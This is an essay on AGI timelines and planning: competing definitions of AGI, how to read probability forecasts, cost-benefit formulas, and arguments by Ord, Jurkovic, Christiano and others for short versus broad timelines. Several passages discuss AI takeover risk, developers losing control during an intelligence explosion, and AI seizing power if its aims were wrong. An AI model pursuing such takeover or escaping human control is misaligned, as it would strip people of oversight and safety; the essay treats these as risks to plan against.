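# Whether AGI is near enough to act on now

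## What "near enough to act on" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive work. Some well-informed people expect it next year, some expect it in thirty years, and some think it is already here. Meanwhile, a treasury has to decide this year whether to fund research on controlling advanced AI, a legislature whether to pass a bill on the largest models, a student whether to begin six years of medical training or choose something shorter, and a utility whether to start building a power station. Each of them has to judge, explicitly or by default, how near AGI is for the purposes of that decision.

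### Rival definitions

The term "AGI" became popular in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024) that some researchers thought their field had become too focused on narrow machines like the chess computer Deep Blue. They wanted a name for the broadly capable machine the field had once aimed to build. Early definitions included physical work, such as making coffee or fixing a car, but most of the field dropped that part when robots lagged behind software. Many later narrowed the definition again, to the "economically valuable" tasks a person can do at a computer, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025).

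The definitions of AGI now in use describe different events. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, means a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have. His definition is much stricter, because a system missing even one capability fails, so a machine could meet OpenAI's definition years before it met his. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI from 0 to 100% on tests adapted from those psychologists give to people, using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which classifies human cognitive abilities. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the systems of 2024 and 2025 fail that standard because it requires them to match humans across the full range of abilities,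 and they were strong on knowledge but weak on storing long-term memories.

The dates people give for AGI depend partly on how they define it. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, recounts that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. An article in *Nature* in February 2026 also declared that machines had reached human-level intelligence. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, summarises its definition as breadth plus depth, without requiring perfection or universality. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Yet Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported the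 same year that Hassabis thought AGI was two to three years off. Both men were judging the AI of 2026, and much of the gap between their dates comes from where each sets the threshold.

Researchers have never agreed on an empirical test for AGI, so no test can settle whether it has arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that Brockman gave no definition or evidence threshold. Even on a single benchmark, a model's score can depend heavily on the software used to run it. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The testers say that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. To reduce the problem, researchers at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a scale running from "emerging" through "competent"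 to "superhuman". Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, notes that their 2025 update rated AI as only "emerging".

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in a 2026 essay that the term AGI has outlived its usefulness. She calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The vagueness did little harm while AI was far from all of them, because everyone who used the term was pointing in roughly the same direction. But AI's abilities have turned out to be uneven, far ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others, so it is likely to meet the various definitions at widely separated dates. It had once seemed possible that AI would improve smoothly, from mouse to chimpanzee to human, and meet them all at about the same time. Today's systems already exceed some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Toner writes that in a single conversation, one person may use AGI to mean OpenAI's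 o3 model with tools, another an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and a third a replica of the human brain, consciousness included.

Her solution is to name the milestone that is supposed to change everything and explain why it would. Her candidates include fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as a person, and AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord defends the term "AGI" by comparing it to a cloud. Hikers climbing into a cloud can't say at which step they entered it, but they were right to rope themselves together beforehand. Ord grants that the concept becomes less useful close up and that it is already "a bit misty", so he and Toner disagree less than it seems. Whether a planner needs a clear boundary depends on the purpose. A general warning that something very large may be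 coming doesn't need one, but a statute does, and Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation fitting every definition of AGI is "simply impossible". Toner's milestones are also imprecise, since nobody will be able to name the exact day on which AI research became fully automated, but people who disagree about when that will happen are at least talking about the same thing.

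Hanna and Bender (2025) go further in *The Myth of AGI*, arguing that the term refers to no particular imminent technology and that its definitions mostly serve the financial interests of the people trying to build it. If they are right, the question of when AGI will arrive has no answer. Their objection has less force against a concrete milestone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses one called the Superhuman AI Researcher, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than the AI. Whether a company is in that position doesn't depend on the motives of the people asking.

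A single forecaster's timeline also depends on which milestone they are forecasting. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but they give only a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Two related terms also need careful definition. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change civilisation. Ord's examples are AI that could take power from humanity if its aims were wrong, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress. The researcher Ajeya Cotra has used an economic definition, under which it is software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast. AI could easily meet Ord's standard without meeting Cotra's. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly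 all cognitive tasks. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence.

### Three dates for one technology

Even for a single milestone, "when" can refer to different dates. Mowshowitz (2026) lists six in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Three matter most to a planner: when a capability exists, when it changes the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer alter the course of events (the "point of no return").

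Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that the three could be far apart in time. Economic growth follows AI capabilities slowly, because firms have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors, and the AI has to become cheaper than the workers it replaces. Taking political power might require much less. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive for ordinary office work, but it could still be the power behind a political faction. So people might lose control of events while economic growth still looked normal.

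Kokotajlo uses European conquest as a precedent for a point of no return that comes before an economic boom. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output was still on its ancient trend. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Kokotajlo calls the analogy imperfect and accepts that the order could be reversed, with the boom coming years before any point of no return. The argument therefore shows that the two can happen at different times, but not which comes first.

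Different planners need different dates. A company guarding its models against theft should care about the day the capability exists, because the models are worth stealing from then on. A labour ministry should care more about when jobs are affected, which may be years later. A government that wants to keep the power to intervene has to work back from the point of no return, and it may get no clear signal when that point has passed.

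### How to read a timeline

In this field, a timeline is a forecaster's probability distribution over possible arrival dates. The one below is an invented example of a forecast made at the end of 2026 for one well-defined milestone.

| Milestone arrives in | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 14% | 24% |
| 2029 | 11% | 35% |
| 2030 | 8% | 43% |
| 2031 | 7% | 50% |
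| 2032–2036 | 20% | 70% |
| 2037–2046 | 14% | 84% |
| 2047–2056 | 6% | 90% |
| After 2056, or never | 10% | 100% |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2028, but this forecaster still sees a 76% chance that 2028 will end without the milestone. The median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, is the end of 2031. The 80% interval runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2056, with a 10% chance of arrival before it and a 10% chance of arrival later or never. Half of the probability falls in the first five years, and the next 40% is spread over the following 25, a stretched-out later part that statisticians call a long right tail. Real forecasts often have this shape. Ord reproduces one of Kokotajlo's with a mode of 2028, a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050.

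An advocate of urgent action and a sceptic can both truthfully cite one such table for opposite headlines, because it puts the chance of the milestone arriving within three years above one in three but below one half.

Some newspapers have misled readers by confusing the mode of a forecast with its median. When the AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, its forecasters thought 2027 was the most likely year, while Kokotajlo's median was 2028. By January 2026 his median had moved to December 2030. Several newspapers compared the old mode with newer medians, which exaggerated the change, and some implied that the group had once been confident of 2027. The AI Futures Project corrected this in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

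A median can also move when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 2027 and 2028 pass without the milestone arriving. The imaginary forecaster strikes out those two rows and scales the remaining 76% up to 100%. The new median is the end of 2034, which is six years away instead of five, although the forecaster has learned only that the milestone didn't arrive in those two years. The original table gave a 76% chance of that happening, though onlookers will probably call it a failed prediction.

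### From a forecast to a decision

"When will it arrive?" is a question about the world. "What is worth doing now?" is a question about a particular measure, and a forecast supplies only one of the numbers it needs. In rough form, a measure is worth taking if

*p* × *B* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the milestone arrives while the measure is in place and still useful, *B* is the harm the measure would then prevent, and *C* is its cost. The stakes enter through *B*. Lead time, the wait between deciding on a measure and its taking effect, enters through *p*.

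Suppose an emergency plan costs $2 million, can be ready within weeks, and would prevent $100 million of damage if AGI arrived next year. If the chance of AGI arriving next year is 10%, the plan's expected benefit is $10 million, five times its cost. The plan is worth having even though its owner thinks it will probably go unused that year.

Suppose a training programme costs $1 billion, takes eight years to build, and would prevent $5 billion of harm, but only if it is finished before AGI arrives. If a ministry puts the chance of AGI within eight years at 90%, it estimates a 10% chance of finishing in time, so the expected benefit is at most $500 million, half the cost. The high probability of AGI is the reason to turn this programme down.

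Lead time does not always matter so much. Ord allows about five years to plan, write and publish a book and for readers to absorb it. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Under the invented forecast above, it would keep half, which might still make it the best use of the author's time.

Whether to act now also depends on how easily the action can be undone. A ministry can repeal a reporting rule in a year if it proves pointless, but a half-built power station is hard to sell. When a choice is hard to undo and better information is coming, waiting has a value of its own, which economists call option value. But delay can also be irreversible if the point of no return comes during the wait.

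Some mistakes that look like bad forecasts are actually bad decisions. Ord imagines a mayor who knows that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year but carries on as before, because the experts also consider it credible that the volcano will not erupt. Mowshowitz similarly considers a plan bad if it assumes that the crucial events cannot come in 2027, or if it has no fallback in case they come later.

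The formula has a weakness when applied to AGI. If *B* includes the survival of humanity, almost any *p* makes the left-hand side enormous, so the formula seems to justify any measure. The decision then depends on whether the measure would reduce the danger, and estimates of that are often less reliable than the forecasts. This is one reason why people with identical timelines can disagree about policy. People whose timelines differ by decades can also agree, since the emergency plan above passes the test at both 10% and 90%. No single date makes AGI "near enough to act on", because it can be near enough to justify one measure while being too distant to justify another and too close for a third to work.

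Governments, companies and individuals can take four broad positions. They can plan on AGI within about three years and put nearly all their effort into measures that would be ready by then. They can plan for a wide range of dates, with some work meant for an early arrival and some that is useful only if AGI comes late. They can act on what AI is likely to be able to do in the next one to three years, regardless of when AGI arrives. Or they can leave AGI forecasts out of policy and govern the AI already in use by its current effects.

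## The case for planning on AGI within three years

People can plan on AGI arriving within three years without being sure that it will. Some people who want to put nearly all their effort into the next three years think AGI will probably arrive by then. Others put the chance below one half, but consider that far too high to ignore because the AI may be beyond human control.

### One chance in three within a year

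In November 2026, Paul Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He meant AI that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. Patel's summary describes it as powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He used to head the US government's AI Safety Institute, now heads the Alignment Research Center, and recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking as a private citizen.

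Christiano's main short-term worry, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, is that AI companies are automating their own research. Automation gives them more and better research labour, which produces better AI, which can do still more of the research. If this loop runs fast enough, it produces an "intelligence explosion", during which Christiano thinks it quite likely that developers would lose control of their systems. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. The 10% and the 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence are both his personal judgements, and dividing one by the other would not give the odds that superintelligence leads to a takeover, because only the 10% allows for the possibility that developers slow down.

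Christiano doubts that a company could build such a system and hold it back until it was safe, because the companies' security is too weak. Anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run the model if they have enough chips. He sees a good chance that a very powerful system, or the methods for building it, would leak or be stolen while a company delayed its release. If China took the technology during the explosion, the companies could no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. He therefore wants them to pause algorithmic progress, the search for better ways to build and train AI, until they can protect their weights and research secrets.

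In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, the pause should also last until alignment is ready, meaning that developers can make AI do what people intend. That could take far longer than improving security, which a company can buy. Christiano thinks no single current approach to alignment has more than a 50% chance of working on a superintelligence.

People who fear superintelligence disagree about pausing now. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) calls for a pause on AI research as soon as possible. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) argues that if a global pause proves impossible, safety-minded companies should save their lead and use it for alignment research at the last moment, when they will have the most advanced AI to help.

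### Six to twelve months to slow down

Nikola Jurkovic, who has led several workshops and co-led a war game on short timelines, gives a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows development (*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, 2026). He expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically during 2027. His main evidence is an assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. He argues that if the leading company has not solved alignment when research takes off, in a substantial share of cases only a pause or "aggressive pacing", a strict limit on the speed of development, will avoid catastrophe. He says either would have to come in the next six to twelve months.

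He sees three promising routes for people without technical skills. They can press the AI companies to slow down without waiting for a government. They can lobby California for a law or an executive order. They can also lobby Congress or the Trump administration, but that route depends on a major incident within six months, about ten times as severe as an earlier one involving the AI platform Hugging Face.

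Jurkovic thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are working on plans that are unlikely to produce results within a year, and that they should probably switch. He does not dismiss all slower work. He wants outside technical experts to measure AI progress and collect evidence of danger so that there is a basis for a pause, and he wants some researchers to keep working on alignment and control in case superintelligence does come soon.

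Jurkovic's advice was gentler two years earlier. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024), he gave a median of the end of 2027 for AGI, defined as AI able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. He held much the same principle, that people should concentrate on what they must finish before AGI because AGI can do the rest, but he mainly told readers to hurry. He suggested that anyone planning to spend a year at an ordinary software firm to gain credentials consider applying directly to an AGI company. He also advised readers to look after their health and stay out of debt, since debt could cost them a security clearance. The technical priority then was finding safe ways to hand research over to AI agents. By 2026 he was mainly looking for ways to slow the companies down before they handed it over.

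The earlier post also described a year-by-year scenario in which, by late 2026, employees at AI companies would be badly frightened and the government would have all but nationalised the companies. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees had begun asking by then whether the company should stop training better models. But Congress was still working on bills, and the federal government had not taken over the companies. That may be one reason Jurkovic now looks first to the companies and to California.

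### Why early dates might deserve extra weight

Jurkovic's deadline is stricter than his forecast alone would justify. His median forecast for superintelligence is early 2028, which leaves a 50% chance that it comes later, and a project that takes two years to produce results could still matter in many of those cases. To set such projects aside, he needs a reason to give the early cases more weight than their probability alone would.

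A reader of the 2024 post asked how anyone could still have influence if AGI was so close. The reader thought that either the outcome was already settled or one person could shift it by 0.1% at most. Jurkovic answered that a short timeline may make the problem harder to influence but also makes it more neglected, so each additional person adds a larger share to the total effort. He could have added that 0.1% is not small here, since cutting the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves about eight million lives on average.

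Spelled out, the leverage argument goes like this:

1. Safety work helps only if people finish it before AGI arrives.
2. The sooner AGI arrives, the less work people will have done by then, counting everything from the past and everything still to come.
3. Returns diminish. People tend to take the most promising problems first, so an extra year of work achieves more when the total is small.
4. A planner should therefore weight each possible date by its probability multiplied by what an extra year of work would achieve if AGI came then.

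If every 1% increase in total work reduces the danger by about the same amount, the value of one more person-year aimed at a given date is proportional to

*p* × *t* / *N*

where *p* is the probability of that date, *t* is tractability (how much a 1% increase in work reduces the danger) and *N* is the total number of person-years that people will have worked by then.

In one invented scenario, AGI arrives after one year, with a probability of 20% and a total of 10,000 person-years of safety work. In another, it arrives after fifteen years, with a probability of 80% and a total of 100,000 person-years. In both, a 1% increase in work cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. An extra person-year is 0.01% of the early total, so it cuts the chance of catastrophe by 10 in a million if AGI comes early. Multiplying by the 20% probability gives 2 in a million. The same calculation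 for the late scenario gives 0.8 in a million. A planner with these estimates should aim the extra year at the early scenario, even though it is only a quarter as likely, because it accounts for 71% of the combined expected benefit.

### How much anyone can achieve in a year

That result depends on assuming that a 1% increase in work does as much good in one year as in fifteen. The obvious objection is that it does less good in one year, because experiments, legislation and training new researchers all take time. The next table lowers the tractability of the early scenario and keeps every other number fixed.

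| Effect of 1% more work in the early scenario, compared with the late one | Value if aimed at early AGI (per million) | Value if aimed at late AGI (per million) |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Half | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Two fifths | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A quarter | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A tenth | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Above two fifths, the extra year should go to the early scenario, although it is unlikely, and below that it should go to the late one. Two people with the same timeline could disagree completely about what to do because one thinks a year is enough to change something and the other does not.

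California is the best available test of Jurkovic's optimism, since he specifically recommends it. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) repeats Jurkovic's count of only 15 people working full-time on AI safety and state legislation there. On that count, one more person would increase the effort by about 7%, so the work is certainly neglected. The prospects for making progress are less encouraging. California laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, around Jurkovic's median date. Anything faster needs a two-thirds vote for urgency, a place in the budget, an executive order or emergency powers. The US Justice Department also has a task force targeting AI laws, including California's.

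Hashim and his co-authors are more hopeful, though they accept that federal legislation looks unlikely if only a few months remain. A report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended in November 2026 that California should be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and to order emergency shutdowns. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, said he would work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations. This makes fast action in California plausible, though a law would reduce the danger only if it slowed the companies in practice.

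Jurkovic used to be less confident that outsiders could make a difference. His 2024 post left the AI safety community off its list of important players because he thought people outside the companies and government would have little influence without money, reputation or connections. If that is still true, an extra campaigner may achieve little even if there are few campaigners.

Each measure's tractability therefore has to be judged separately. A campaign for an executive order might clear the two-fifths threshold, while a new research institute that needs three years to hire its staff scores close to zero in the early scenario. The leverage argument supports the campaign but not the institute, even though both are "AI safety work".

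*N* is also hard to count because it should include only work that would help in the scenario concerned. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate between two researchers, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that people trying to reduce existential risk already put too much into plans for AGI within ten years, at the expense of plans that would help if it takes longer. If he is right, slow-maturing research may be the neglected work. Suppose it receives only 20,000 of the 100,000 person-years in the late scenario, and that a 1% increase in it does as much good as before. An extra person-year of it would then be worth 4 in a million, twice the best figure for early AGI.

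### What would change their minds

Jurkovic has already moved away from a three-year timeline once. In February 2026 he added a note to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* that put his median for AGI at the end of 2029, because his predictions for 2025 had been "a bit too bullish" and AI had affected the real world less than he expected. In November, after METR's assessment, he moved the median earlier, to around the end of 2027. Evidence that AI was not speeding up research after all should push his median later again.

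Other forecasters with short timelines respond to similar evidence. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts for when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They made the change because the length of coding task that AI can complete had been doubling faster than they had assumed, about every four months by Kokotajlo's estimate, and because a new Anthropic model impressed him. A long stall in that trend would be a reason to lengthen the forecasts again.

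A quiet year would be weaker evidence, but it should still count. Suppose someone reaches Christiano's 1 in 3 by giving even odds to two scenarios. In the first, research is taking off and superintelligence has a two-thirds chance of arriving within the year. In the second, it has no chance of arriving in that time. If the year passes without superintelligence, the probability of the first scenario should fall from 50% to 25%, which could still be enough to justify some emergency measures.

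Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposes that people focused on AI catastrophe should seriously reconsider if the situation in 2028 feels basically as it did in 2025. Valentine suspects that predicted dates for AGI will keep slipping while it remains "just around the corner", but admits that the test is vague. Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and AI researchers had expected too little, while AI company leaders had expected slightly too much.

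Bets are another common way to hold forecasters accountable, but they work badly here. When a reader offered Jurkovic a bet on the date of superintelligence, he declined for the time being, saying he was unsure whether either of them would be alive afterwards or whether money would still have value. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If the companies pause in 2027 and superintelligence has not arrived by the end of 2028, that will not show whether the original forecast was right.

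## The case for planning across a wide range of dates

A planner who doubts that AGI will arrive within three years can prepare for a range of dates instead of betting on a later one. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that most people should replace short or long timelines with a "broad" one, which gives real weight to every date from next year to several decades away, and should make plans that take the whole range into account.

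### Why the range is so wide

Ord's first reason is that well-informed people disagree by decades. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, put his median for the full automation of remote work at 2045. Anyone who plans only for the few years around either date has to be nearly certain that the other side is wrong, and Ord thinks nobody is entitled to that much confidence. When two equally able and informed people ("epistemic peers" in philosophy) disagree, each should expect the other to be closer to the truth about half the time.

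Suppose one forecaster is sure that AGI will come between 2028 and 2032, and another is sure that it will come between 2040 and 2050. Someone who can't tell which forecaster is better should give them equal weight. The combined range then runs from 2028 to 2050, although neither forecaster's range is longer than about ten years.

Ord's second reason is that most forecasters give wide ranges themselves. In 2023, Epoch AI gathered the leading forecasts of transformative AI, and every one had an 80% interval at least 50 years long. Ord's most telling example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who is famous for expecting AGI soon. Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast, described earlier, was for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It had a median of 2030 and an 80% interval stretching past 2050. Although 2028 was his most likely year, he gave only a 27% chance that such AI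 would exist by then.

Ord divides that forecast by US presidential term. It gives a 28% chance that the AI arrives in the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later still. An official who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of being wrong, because there is a 28% chance that the AI arrives before that term and a 37% chance that it arrives after it.

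Kokotajlo's dates have since moved much earlier. In April 2026, he and his colleagues made their median dates for this milestone about a year and a half earlier. By November, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, gave chances of at least 35% that it would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo had previously given a 28% chance for the whole presidential term, which lasts a year longer.

Ord's own forecast, for transformative AI, is later and wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He gave the same median in a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), but said he couldn't rule out an arrival within nine months. His forecast differs from Kokotajlo's partly because they use different milestones. Ord's requires AI to double the pace of science, and an AI could beat every human expert for some time before there were enough chips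 to run the copies needed for that.

If a minister asked for a one-line summary of either forecast, Ord would answer "we don't know". He thinks this is closer to the truth than a median, because most people who hear "four years" take it to mean three to five. They also treat a named year as a deadline and dismiss the forecaster once it has passed. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with the title of *AI 2027*. Seven months after publication, they added a note saying that they "don't know exactly when AGI will be built".

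### Picking a date, or waiting for one

Ord warns of two ways to misuse uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, both of which he considers common in government. One is to treat the uncertainty as permission to assume whichever date is convenient. A minister who hears that experts find anything from 2027 to 2060 credible may pick the date that requires no change to existing plans, since nobody can prove it wrong. Ord's mayor with the volcano makes this mistake.

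A government could instead wait until the experts agree. Ord thinks the uncertainty will probably last until the events have begun, and by then a government will have time only for crude emergency measures. A minister who decides to wait is therefore in effect choosing those measures, perhaps without realising it.

Ord gave Wiblin a fuller version of the volcano example, in which some experts think the volcano could erupt within a year and others think it could be ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan straight away. But if the town only plans an evacuation and the volcano doesn't erupt for ten years, it will have wasted the time in which it could have built the earthworks. Ord would therefore have the town start work on both now.

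### Hedging against an early arrival

The evacuation plan is a hedge against an outcome that may not happen but would do serious harm if people were unprepared for it. Ord recommends giving early dates somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared if AGI arrived early. This is a mild form of the leverage argument for concentrating on the next three years.

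Planners can favor early dates to different degrees. Suppose a foundation puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 20%. If it spends 20% of its budget on work that would be ready in time, it is following the probabilities. If it spends 35%, it is hedging against an early arrival. If it spends 95%, it is betting on an early arrival and has almost nothing in place for the 80% chance that AI comes later.

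By this standard, Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge far too little. He told Wiblin that this is a bigger mistake than the overconfidence about short timelines he sees among his colleagues. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety have gone past hedging into betting, but says he can't be sure because nobody has a full list of what they are working on.

A good argument for preparing for an early arrival is that the work often keeps its value if AGI comes late, whereas a ten-year programme is useless if AGI comes in two years. For example, a company that protects its model weights from theft in 2027 will still benefit from that protection in 2035. Planners should therefore favour work that would be useful in either case, even if they don't think an early arrival is especially likely.

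But some short-term work does harm if AGI is late. Ord worries about campaigners who give up their principles to please whichever politicians and companies are now in charge, and who may have to live with the result for decades. He also worries about people who insist that AGI is one or two years away. If they're wrong, the public may stop listening to warnings about AI just when those warnings become accurate. Securing model weights doesn't carry either of these risks.

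### The world of 2035

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the world will look much like today's, with the same US president and probably the same leading companies and basic technology. In that case, Ord would expect something close to the story in *AI 2027*, in which a company recklessly lets AI improve itself.

By 2035 much of this could have changed. An investment bubble might have burst and put today's leading companies out of business. The technology might be different too, since nobody had built a large language model nine years before Ord wrote. US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China might have backfired, because China would have had 13 years to build its own chip industry. China might also have invaded Taiwan, where the West gets most of its advanced chips. AI might have pushed unemployment into double digits, and voters might want regulation that no legislature would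 consider now.

Ord concludes that people should be less keen on measures tailored to today's politicians and companies, and more open to measures that could not succeed today. He told Wiblin that starting a European rival to the American AI companies would be pointless if AGI were two years away, but might be the most important project of all if it were ten. Similarly, slowing AI down could become a way to win elections if there were mass unemployment. Ord also suggests spending less time on daily AI news, since the company in the lead this month may not exist by the time the lead matters.

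Export controls show how the case for a policy can reverse depending on when AGI arrives. Denying China chips helps most if AGI arrives before China can make its own. The later AGI arrives, the more time China has to catch up or get ahead. Ord notes that the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls, but was focused on shorter timelines.

### When a slow project wins

Many valuable projects take five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field, finishing a doctorate or rising to a senior post in government. In 2009, for example, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. When he began writing *The Precipice*, a book on risks to humanity's survival, he feared AGI might be too close for the book to matter. Afterwards he assumed there was certainly no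 time for another.

He now thinks he overestimated the force of that argument. A 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within the five years a book takes still leaves the book with 80% of its expected value. A quick project would therefore be the better choice only if the book had been just slightly better to begin with.

In general, if *q* is the chance that AI arrives before the slow project pays off, and the quick project is sure to finish in time, the slow one is the better choice when

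*value of slow project* ÷ *value of quick project* > 1 ÷ (1 − *q*)

If the chance *q* that the slow project comes too late is 20%, that project has to be 1.25 times as good as the quick one to match its expected value. If *q* is 60%, the slow project keeps only 40% of its value on average, so it has to be 2.5 times as good. The required multiple is lower if the quick project could also come too late. A 10% chance of that would reduce the 2.5 to 2.25.

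Ord notes another disadvantage of slow projects. AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, so direct work done today may achieve more, and he thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. The last column of the table shows the results if this effect doubles the value of the quick project.

| Chance that AI arrives first | Value the slow project keeps | How many times as good it must be | The same, if quick work counts double |
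|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 60% | 40% | 2.5 | 5 |
| 80% | 20% | 5 | 10 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 | 20 |

Slow projects can clear each of these hurdles. Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, and he told Wiblin that some slow projects could be 10 or 100 times better than the quick alternative. A project ten times as good would still be the better choice with *q* at 80%, or an equally good one if quick work counts double. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI. He also thinks people put too much weight on how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete. They might well regret the project, but it could still have been the right choice given what they knew.

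The calculation overstates the value of slow projects, partly because it gives them their full value if AI arrives at any time after the fifth year. The benefits of a book or a movement are spread over many years. Suppose they come evenly in years six to ten, and there is a further 20% chance that AI arrives in those years, cutting off half of the benefits on average. The project then keeps 70% of its value instead of 80%, and has to be 1.43 times as good.

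The larger problem is the estimate of how good the slow project would be, because Ord's examples all succeeded. One is the field of AI governance, which Allan Dafoe, one of its founders, described to him ten years ago and which now employs hundreds of people. Most new organisations don't grow to 10,000 members, and most books don't change their readers' careers. A project that would be 20 times as good as the alternative if it succeeded, but has a 10% chance of succeeding, is only twice as good on average, which clears the hurdle at 20% but not at 60%.

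### When new evidence arrives

The choice between 20% and 60% therefore matters, and Ord's reasoning from disagreement is of limited help in making it. He gave his median in July, before METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up due to AI alone was 1.7 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

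Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats this as strong evidence for shorter timelines, because AI is closer to automating its own research than he had thought and is approaching that point faster. Someone who kept the same forecast after November because experts had disagreed in July would be ignoring what the experts have learned since. Ord argues for respecting disagreement among people who have seen the same evidence, and anyone who made a forecast before the METR assessment hadn't seen that evidence.

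The new evidence has not settled the disagreement, however. Tadepalli, who had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier article, thinks in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people are changing their forecasts too quickly. METR studied the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines doubt the next step, from AI that can do AI research to AI that beats top experts at everything, because it may depend on data from other fields that takes a long time to collect. Tadepalli argues that METR's findings give those people no reason to change their minds about that step. Davidson disagrees in part, and thinks the findings make it moderately more likely that AI progress will keep accelerating to superintelligence once AI research is automated. Since two well-informed readers of the same report still differ on the point that matters most, the right response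 is probably to shift the whole distribution of dates earlier but keep its long tail of late ones.

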